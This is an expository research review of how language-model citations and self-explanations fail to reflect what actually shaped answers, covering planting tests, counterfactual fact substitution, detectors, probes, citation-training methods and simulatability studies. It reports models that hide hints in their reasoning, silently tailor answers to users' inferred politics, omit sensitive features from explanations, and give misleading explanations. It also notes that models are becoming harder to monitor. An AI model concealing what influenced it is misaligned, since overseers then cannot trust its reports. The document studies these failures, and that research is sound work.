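The Joker example shows that the citation marker is unreliable. A passage that fully supported the claim was in the prompt, but the model cited a worse one because of four words. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a source it did not use, but the example doesn't show that the name "Heath Ledger" came from memory. The model could have taken the name from the article about Ledger and then put the wrong number after the sentence.

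The model could even have used the planted words. They sit at the end of a passage that mentions the Joker, and the model was instructed to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan accept that citing the altered passage might therefore count as following instructions, and they have not checked by hand how often this is the case. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes inserting text doesn't change where the model gets its answer.

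To tell whether the answer came from the cited article or from the system's memory, researchers need a different experiment, such as changing the actor's name in the article and checking whether the answer changes too.

A citation that doesn't change in the planting test can also be unfaithful. A model may answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for the passage that best matches that answer. It will keep citing the passage that names Berlin as the capital, whatever anyone adds to the nightlife passage, so the test misses this kind of post-rationalisation completely. The 14% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations. It measures how easily a few added words can change which source the model cites.

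Layout also affects which source the system cites. Selvam and Ghosh found pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and came from the same search. They rewrote one page of each pair both as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. Across 113 pairs, the structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, while the total number of citations did not rise. In one pair, both pages said that a passport must be valid for six months. The rewritten page got no citations as prose and three or four as structured text.

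GPT-5.4 stated the facts found on both pages about equally often in both versions, so layout seems to have affected which source it cited more than what the answer said. The extra citations may still be faithful, since a model may draw more on text that is easier to parse. The measured effect of layout on whether a page was cited at all was 4.5 percentage points, but the margin of error included zero, so it is unclear whether there is an effect.

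A reader can still check a claim by opening the cited page, but shouldn't treat the list of citations as a ranking of how much each page mattered to the answer. If an answer cites one page six times and another once, part of the difference may come from the answer's use of bullet points.

### How one model decides to cite

Maria Heuss, who worked on the planting test, has since looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

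Activation patching takes some of the numbers a model computes internally during one run and copies them into another run. If this changes how likely the model is to open a citation bracket after its answer, that part of the computation affects citing.

The model first links the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question. The question's text is identical in both runs, but swapping the model's internal representation of that one word was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The middle layers then seem to combine many signals, all of which must be present. Corrupting a single component there removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could produce it alone.

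Van Dort and Heuss could also directly change whether the model cited a passage. Strengthening the relevant components by a fifth restored over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly omitted, and the answers hardly changed. Weakening a stricter selection of components removed 9 of 13 citations that shouldn't have been there. If the model cited a passage because it had used it to build the answer, its internal representation of the answer word should be central to whether it cites, but that representation was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a shortcut running in parallel with producing the answer may determine whether the model cites.

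This would explain much about the planting test, because appending "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage creates the kind of name match that Llama responds to. The need for several signals at once might also explain why planted phrases drew far more citations to relevant passages than to random ones, though that result comes from a different, much larger model.

The study doesn't establish that citing and answering are separate, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. Their design also favoured the shortcut they found. An unrelated sentence would normally name a different country, so a model could tell a useful document from a useless one just by matching the name. A document stating that Uganda exports coffee would be a harder test, because it would name the right country without containing the answer.

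### Influences that the model leaves out

The opposite failure occurs when something in the prompt shapes the answer and the model doesn't mention it. For a typical question in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, GPT-5.4 retrieved 12 different documents and cited six, so uncited documents could have shaped the answer.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, looked for such influences by removing one passage at a time and generating the answer again. In their worked example, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, they report that seven uncited passages changed the output while one of the cited passages had little effect. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single question put to a model with 3 billion parameters. Their measure also counts any change of wording as influence, and they set the threshold so that about half the passages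 would count as influential regardless of how much they changed the output.

Better evidence comes from experiments that plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

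In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two early-2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering would acknowledge hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. These rates are low, but such models may still be an improvement on their predecessors. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

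Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier 39%. Young thinks his more explicit hints, a more generous standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model all contributed. Neither figure is therefore the model's overall honesty rate.

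The standard alone can change the result a great deal. For the professor hint, a method that mostly searched for telltale phrases counted 97.3% of the reasoning as acknowledging the hint. A stricter judge, which required the reasoning to show that the answer depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor but often went on to argue for the answer as if they had chosen it on its merits. A reviewer who reads such reasoning learns that the hint was there but could easily conclude that it made no difference.

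Young's figures, like a planting test without a control, don't separate the hint's influence from chance. A model that switched to option C by chance would be counted as influenced by the hint, even though it had no influence to acknowledge. Some of the apparent concealment probably comes from these chance switches.

A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, users may not see the mention, because many products show them only the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning.

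All these hints came in the user's message. In an agent or a search assistant, much of what could sway an answer comes from web pages, emails or stored notes that tools retrieve. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where a hint comes from. They used 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, several of them released in 2026.

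In one of their scenarios, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt also contains evidence of the user's political views. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model has to infer the views. It appears either in the user's message or, word for word the same, in the result of a tool call. Gema and colleagues then check whether the answer takes the user's side and whether the reasoning records a decision to tailor it. They combine the two in a measure of silent influence:

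share of answers that follow silently = share that follow × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's views and 40% of those record the decision to do so, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow the user's views without recording that decision.

All 15 models were more likely to follow the user's views silently, without recording that decision, when the evidence of those views came from a tool. The increase ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points. Silent following was also usually more common when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material. When a tool returned raw material, the largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, silently followed the user's views in about a quarter of its answers at its lower reasoning setting.

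Part of the difference may be coincidence. Gema and colleagues count only cases where the same model stayed neutral without the evidence, but each topic has two sides, so some answers will match the user's views by luck. If evidence in a tool result has less effect than evidence in the user's message, a larger share of the matches will be luck, and the model will have less influence to report. The experiment also supplied a single ready-made tool call, whereas a working agent chooses its own calls and makes many.

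Gema and colleagues tried to reduce silent following by instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent following between tool results and user messages shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, it shrank mainly because silent following became *more* common for evidence in the user's message.

The harness's log would still contain the email that swayed the answer, so a reviewer could discover its influence, but only without help from the model's account. In Selvam and Ghosh's searches, each of the dozen documents behind a typical answer could be up to 10,000 characters long.

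## Can software tell a used source from an unused one?

Few people will read a dozen 10,000-character documents to find out which ones shaped an answer. A program could help by marking the citations that have no real connection to what the model wrote. To test such a program, researchers need answers whose origin they already know. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) built a set of these in *Cited but Unused* by changing facts in the retrieved passages.

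### Changing a fact and asking again

The method, counterfactual value substitution, starts with an answer the model gave when it was given retrieved passages. Software finds a date or number that appears in both the answer and the passages, replaces it with a false one everywhere in the passages and their titles, and asks the model the same question again. If the model now reports the false value, it took the value from the passages. If it repeats the original, which is no longer anywhere in the prompt, it took the value from parametric memory.

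One question was when Apple made the first iPhone. The software changed the year in the passages from 2007 to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone "was made and released on June 29, 1967". The answer is absurd, but the model took it from the passages it cited.

Another question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The software changed the film's year in the passages from 1977 to 1952. The model still gave 1977 and cited three passages, none of which now contained that year, so the method counts the claim as coming from memory. That label covers only the year, and the actor's name, which was the answer to the question, could have come from memory or from the passages.

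Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open models with 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need longer answers. The table covers the claims for which the method gave a result.

| Model | Claims from memory | Claims decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% |
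| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, though the margins of error for the three largest models overlap. Model family matters at least as much, since Llama's rate is nearly double that of the Qwen model closest in size. All six are small models from 2024. Abbas and colleagues think larger ones would answer from memory more often, but they tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

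The models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89–100% of the claims made from memory had a citation.

### How much of the rate comes from the test itself

The rates depend heavily on how far the software moves the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For the 14B model, the figures were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting a wildly wrong date is good judgement, so the test partly measures how implausible the edit was. In one case the software moved the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, and it is hard to fault the model for sticking to 1037, so the smallest edits give the fairest estimate. The prompt matters too. Adding four example answers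 with citations to a prompt that had none raised the 7B model's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

The test also leaves out about 30% of the ASQA answers, which had no date or number that the software could change. Between 19% and 24% of the altered runs produced an answer with neither the true value nor the false one, and Abbas and colleagues discarded them. They can't tell whether models used their sources more or less in those cases.

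An early version of the test changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could read about an event in "2029" under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". If it answered 2016, the test recorded an answer from memory, even though the model may have read the year in the title. People discovered this error when they judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of unedited titles. Changing the titles as well, and dropping questions that contained the value, cut the rate of answers recorded as coming from memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7B model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

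The largest Qwen model often flagged a problem with the altered source. When the software changed the date of the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the model reported 2029 and added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, it reported the altered value, gave or implied the one it had memorized, and questioned the source. The 7B model did this once and Llama five times.

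Abbas and colleagues count these 140 answers as coming from the passages because they report the altered value. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Such an answer is probably the best the model could give a person overseeing it, because it contains both the source's claim and a warning that the claim may be wrong. These answers also make the test harder to use on more capable models, which may notice altered facts more often.

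### Entailment checking

Substitution requires the system to write a new answer for every claim tested. A detector is meant to use less computation by scoring each claim without a new answer. Abbas and colleagues compared ten detectors on the same claims using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random claim from memory than to a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

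| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment checking | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.45–0.55 |
| ContextCite | How the claim's probability changes as random parts of the context disappear | 0.51 (one model) |
| Removing one passage at a time | The largest drop in the claim's probability | 0.54–0.67 |
| Removing all passages | The change in probability over the whole sentence | 0.62–0.75 |
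| Removing all passages | The change in the model's uncertainty at the date or number itself | 0.70–0.88 |

Entailment checking is the standard way to verify citations automatically. It uses a separate model, trained to classify whether one text supports another, to compare the claim with the cited passage. As van Dort and Heuss point out, this tests whether a citation is correct, not whether it is faithful. If a model produces the year 1977 from its training data and cites an unaltered passage that gives the same year, even a perfect checker will mark the citation as supported.

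That argument holds for ordinary use, but the near-chance scores in this experiment have a different cause. The checkers read the altered passages, which no longer contained the remembered value. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage lacked the claimed value for all 35 claims from memory, but contained it for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A simple text search for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model gave the claims from memory *higher* support on average (0.329 against 0.214). Abbas and colleagues deny that a weak checker explains the result, and three other entailment models did no better, but all of them seem to have missed contradictions between the claims and the passages. This is also a concern for anyone who uses such a checker to catch wrong dates.

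### Removing part of the context

If a model used a passage to make a claim, deleting the passage should make the model less likely to generate that claim. The simplest test deletes one passage at a time and measures how much the probability of the original sentence falls. This test can miss a used passage when another passage contains the same fact, because the model can still get the fact from the remaining one.

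Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random combinations instead. Their method splits the context into sentences and makes a few dozen random selections, each of which keeps some sentences and drops the rest. For each selection it records *p*, the probability that the model gives to its original response. It then fits a formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

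Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence stayed in and 0 if it was dropped, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's score. The logarithm on the left turns a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can be any size, as a sum of weights can. The fitting procedure also pushes most weights to zero, because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random selections were enough to score 98 sentences.

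Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that if a model answered from memory, the method would attribute the statement to no part of the context. Abbas and colleagues found that, on Qwen2.5-7B, the method's scores were no better than guessing at identifying statements the model made from memory.

They explain that deletion removes support for every possible answer without making the model choose between two. A model that also learned the fact in training will give the same answer after the deletion. Substitution makes the passages conflict with what the model learned, so the new answer has to follow one or the other.

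Removal is better suited to finding influences that the model didn't cite. If an email in the context changed an agent's answer, deleting it should change the answer back, because the model has no memory of the email outside the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite this way to find text that an attacker had planted in the context to control the response.

### The best signal measures what the model knew

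The most accurate detectors in the comparison run the model twice, with the passages and without them, and look only at the point in the answer where the date or number appears. One of them measures entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when one word gets nearly all of it. If the passages barely change the entropy, the model probably gave the date a high probability without them, and the detector marks the claim as suspicious.

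Checking the exact position matters because a sentence contains about a dozen tokens and only one or so carries the date. But in the experiment, the researchers gave the detector that position. When it had to check every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

The useful information comes from the run without passages. The same quantities were no better than guessing on five of the six models when measured with the passages in the prompt. Once the date is in the prompt, the model is confident whether it read the date there or remembered it, so the two cases look the same.

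A model can have a date memorized and still take it from the passage. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims. With the altered passage, it still produced the original value for 29 of those and switched to the altered value for the other 191. Among the 205 claims where it could not produce the value without passages, the test traced only 6 to memory. The detector is therefore good at separating the 220 claims from the 205, which helps because 29 of the 35 claims traced to memory are among the 220. Within the 220, where a reviewer would most need help, its AUROC was only 0.65.

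### When is a warning worth showing?

Suppose a search assistant put a warning beside every claim that the detector suspected. A correct warning stops the reader from being misled about where the claim came from. A false one makes the reader check a sound citation for nothing. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed case cost *c*. If a fraction *p* of the warnings is correct (the detector's precision), the average gain per warning is

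p × c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if p > 1/(1 + c).

If the two errors are equally bad, c = 1 and more than half of the warnings must be correct. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45. At that precision, 55 of every 100 warnings would mislead, so the assistant would do better to show none. Even that figure is favourable, because it comes from Qwen2.5-14B with the 140 answers that questioned their sources left out. With those answers excluded, one claim in five came from memory.

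Precision is much lower when few claims come from memory. At the 7B model's rate of 8.2%, 82 of 1,000 claims would come from memory and 918 from the passages. A detector that correctly flags 60% of the claims from memory and wrongly flags 20% of those from the passages has an AUROC of roughly 0.78, close to that of the real detector. It would give 49 correct warnings and 184 false ones, a precision of 0.21.

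Warnings are easier to justify when a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. At c = 3, at least a quarter of them need to be correct. At that ratio, the detector reduced the total harm from errors by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B but did not reduce it on three of the other models. The largest reduction, 46% on the 14B model at c = 5, required a warning on 35% of all claims, and readers might well start ignoring a warning they see that often.

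### Reading the model's internal state

Abbas and colleagues tested detectors that use a model's output probabilities, and they acknowledge that its internal computations might contain more information. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) examined those computations in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They used Wikipedia passages to build prompts whose answers could come only from the passage or only from the model's memory. If a model could already recall a name, they deleted every mention of that name from the passage. If the model failed three tests of recall, they left the name in. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal values, to distinguish the two cases.

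The best probes scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both kinds of answer count equally. They also worked on new data, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 on a benchmark in which the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Accuracy fell to 0.72 when the passage was about something else but contained the answer's words.

In ordinary retrieval, the answer is often both stored in the model's weights and stated in the retrieved passage. When Brink and colleagues tested such cases, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. They take this to mean that models tend to use the context when both sources are available, which agrees with how often Qwen followed altered passages. But they could not independently check where these answers came from. Because each training example offered only one source, the probe could have learned to recognise which source was available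 instead of which one the model used.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' internal states with and without a document. From this comparison they could tell whether the document had been in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. They state that this doesn't prove which source any particular answer used.

A user could also ask the model where its answer came from, but the model might reread the document and guess. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Context or Knowledge*, using four models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. The researchers let the model answer a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, edited these stored results, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document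 or from the model's own knowledge.

Deleting or replacing the stored results for the document never changed the reply. The reply changed every time the stored results for the question and answer were replaced with those from another run that had the same question and answer but a different document. The models' replies therefore depended on something left over from producing the answer and were not just guesses made by rereading.

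Still, what remains might show only that a relevant document was present, rather than which source the model used. Afendulev and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these two possibilities. They also kept only the runs in which the model's answer and its report were as expected, so their results don't show how often such reports are true.

### Training models to report their sources

Training could also teach a model to cite faithfully. Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to do this, and Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the reward has to depend on the citations.

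Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built such a reward from two removal tests. A citation is necessary if the statement becomes less likely without the cited sentences, and sufficient if it stays likely when they are the only context left. If r is the statement, C the whole context and E the cited sentences, adding the two scores gives

[log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)] + [log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)] = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

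The model proposes ten sets of citations for each statement, and training teaches it to prefer the one with the highest reward. The winning sets tended to be slightly longer, so the researchers added random nearby sentences to some of the losing ones, because the model could otherwise have learned just to cite more.

Training and selection together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, determined the score by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The citations became more correct, but it is still unknown whether they also became more faithful. The reward gives little guidance on facts the model already knows, since it will assign a high probability to "Berlin is the capital of Germany" whatever the context contains.

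In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured causal influence directly and used it in training. They asked a model a question with a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or a tool's output, and told it to end with a line naming what it had relied on. They then asked four more times without that information. The information counted as influential if the model had originally given the answer the information suggested and repeated it in at most one of the four reruns. It did not count if the model repeated that answer in at least three reruns or had not given it originally.

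Eleven leading commercial and open models were poor at identifying whether outside information had influenced their answers when that information was a user's suggestion. Nine of them credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of such suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference.

The training method, CREDIT, keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and rewrites only the last line to match the results of the reruns. Zhou and colleagues scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits information that mattered and how often it leaves out information that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. On user suggestions, training raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four trained models ended between 0.85 and 0.90. On science questions with long passages arguing for a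 wrong answer, which the model had not seen in training, the score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

Teaching the same model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not have this effect. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model still got about one response in six wrong. Its performance also depended on which kinds of information the training covered. Training it only on user suggestions lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. Zhou and colleagues warn that a user may take the line "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the model answered independently.

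CREDIT and value substitution also define a used source differently. For 191 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could give the date without the passages but gave the altered date when a passage was changed. Substitution classifies these claims as coming from the passages. CREDIT's removal test would classify most of them as independent of the passages, because the model gives the same date when the original passages are removed. The two tests would therefore disagree on nearly half of that model's claims.

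Which definition to use depends on what the reviewer wants to know. If a reviewer suggests a diagnosis and the model repeats it, the reviewer needs to know whether the model would have given that diagnosis anyway, and removal tests that. Checking whether a mistake in a document will carry over into the answer requires substitution.

Both tests work on any system whose context the reviewer can edit, including commercial models that don't reveal their output probabilities. They require at least one extra answer per claim, and more if the model's output varies from run to run. That is too much for every sentence a search assistant writes, but practical for a single date or dosage that a decision depends on. Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model this way when the stakes are high, even for models they have trained to report their own sources.

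## Does seeing the context help anyone predict the model?

A reviewer who doesn't rerun the model has to judge from the display what it will do next time. Researchers can test whether a display helps with this even if they don't know what happened inside the model. In a simulatability test, they show someone an answer with its explanation, then check whether that person can predict the model's output on a new input.

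### The simulatability test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much five explanation methods helped people predict the behaviour of models that classified text and tables of data. They found clear evidence that the explanations helped in very few cases. LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one for inputs close to a given example, helped with tables. A method based on prototypes helped people predict how the model would respond to altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that ratings measure only how convincing an explanation is.

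*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes two forms of test for how well people can predict a model. In forward simulation, people study some examples with explanations, then predict the model's output on new examples without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input.

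*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapts the counterfactual test to explanations that models write in ordinary language. Some explanations give readers too little information to infer how the model would answer a new question, so the paper scores both generality and precision. An explanation is general if readers can infer answers to many new questions from it, and precise if those answers match the model's. Suppose an assistant refuses a refund and explains that the purchase is more than 30 days old. This explanation is general because the customer can infer the answer for many other purchases. It is precise if the assistant also refuses refunds for other purchases more than 30 days old and doesn't refuse the rest because of their age.

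The result depends on which new questions the researchers ask. For example, a model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. A reader still couldn't predict how the model would answer if asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would use for a dollar bill.

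### How much do explanations improve predictions?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the counterfactual test on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The models ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six are tables of records about people, and the researchers turned each record into a short description. The model had to answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In the six tables, both cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. This avoided impossible people, such as a 35-year-old who went through menopause after 40.

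For each pair, the test had four steps:

1. The model answers one case and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, sees that case, the answer and the similar case. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar case.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both predictions.

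Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the normalised simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. A rise from 90% to 100% is also ten points, but it removes every error, so the gain is 1. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

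The table shows the results for seven of the 18 models. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) | All five predictors wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
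| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Explanations made all 18 models easier to predict, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen family, but there was no such trend among the commercial models. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest gain, at 36.5%. A more capable model's explanations are therefore not necessarily more useful for predicting it.

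Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about at least one case in six. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To estimate how many, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer each question repeatedly. A predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only a small part of the shortfall.

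The gain also shrank when the new case could differ from the original in more features, up to five. Reading why the model predicts that one employee will leave helps a reviewer anticipate its output for very similar employees, but helps less with the rest of the workforce. This is a limitation for a designer, whose future cases may look quite different from any explained so far.

Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users improved predictions more than the full chain of thought did. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. The researchers suggest that this is because the model had been asked to name the important features only in the explanation, and because the relevant points are harder to find in a long text.

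Written reasoning may also cover less of a model's work in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text.

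### When an explanation misleads

One of the self-driving car dilemmas shows how an explanation can lead a reader to the wrong prediction. The car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader of that explanation would expect it to continue regardless of who was in the way. But when the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

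Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Roughly 5–15% of explanations met this definition, with the highest rates among the smallest models. This is only a rough measure of how often explanations mislead, because it includes some cases the predictors would have gotten wrong anyway and leaves out explanations that misled only three or four of the five.

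Explanations were least useful for the car dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning its explanations made predictions less accurate. In a smaller test of questions about social stereotypes, the gains for two models were 3% and 9%. The average across all seven datasets would therefore be a poor guide for someone overseeing a system that makes ethically sensitive decisions.

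In the income data, though, the predictors failed about as often when the two people differed in race, sex or age as when they didn't, so prejudice doesn't seem to have been systematically hidden. Differences in technical features led to more failures. When two breast cancer patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy, all five predictors failed 1.83 times as often as when they did not.

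In individual cases, a model's explanation still left out a sensitive feature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction of a person's income when their race and marital status changed, but its explanation had mentioned neither. This resembles the cases in which hints changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

### Does the explanation have to come from the model itself?

Any sensible argument for a model's answer might help someone predict its next answer, even if the argument has nothing to do with how the model reached the first. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

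In all five model families, a model's own explanations helped people predict its answers more than another model's explanations did. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points of normalised gain for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

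Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from a model having access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models also showed it, and they don't reason before answering. This is evidence that self-explanations contain something specific to the model, though the model may not need to observe its own workings to produce them. For example, a model that tends to give weight to how long someone has been in a job may also tend to write about that.

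The advantage of a model's own explanations is small compared with the gain from another model's explanations. For GPT-5, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the five families, other models' explanations provided about 88–95% of the gain from the model's own. Most of the benefit came from reasons that a different model could supply, like the reconstructed explanations Wick proposed for expert systems. Those reasons may often have been accurate for both models, since models trained on similar text could weigh the same features in similar ways. But a high simulatability score alone doesn't show that a model has reported its own reasoning.

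### When people make the predictions

The results don't show whether seeing retrieved passages, citations and perhaps a list of steps helps a person predict a search assistant. The predictors in this experiment were language models, and they read explanations of decisions about short, structured cases.

Hong and Roth tested people as well as models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The volunteers then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

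The volunteers' accuracy in predicting the model rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38. The normalised gain was about 5%, well below the range in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, although the questions and models were different. With roughly 700 predictions in each condition, the increase in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct predictions, which could be chance. Everyone saw the explanation second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question twice.

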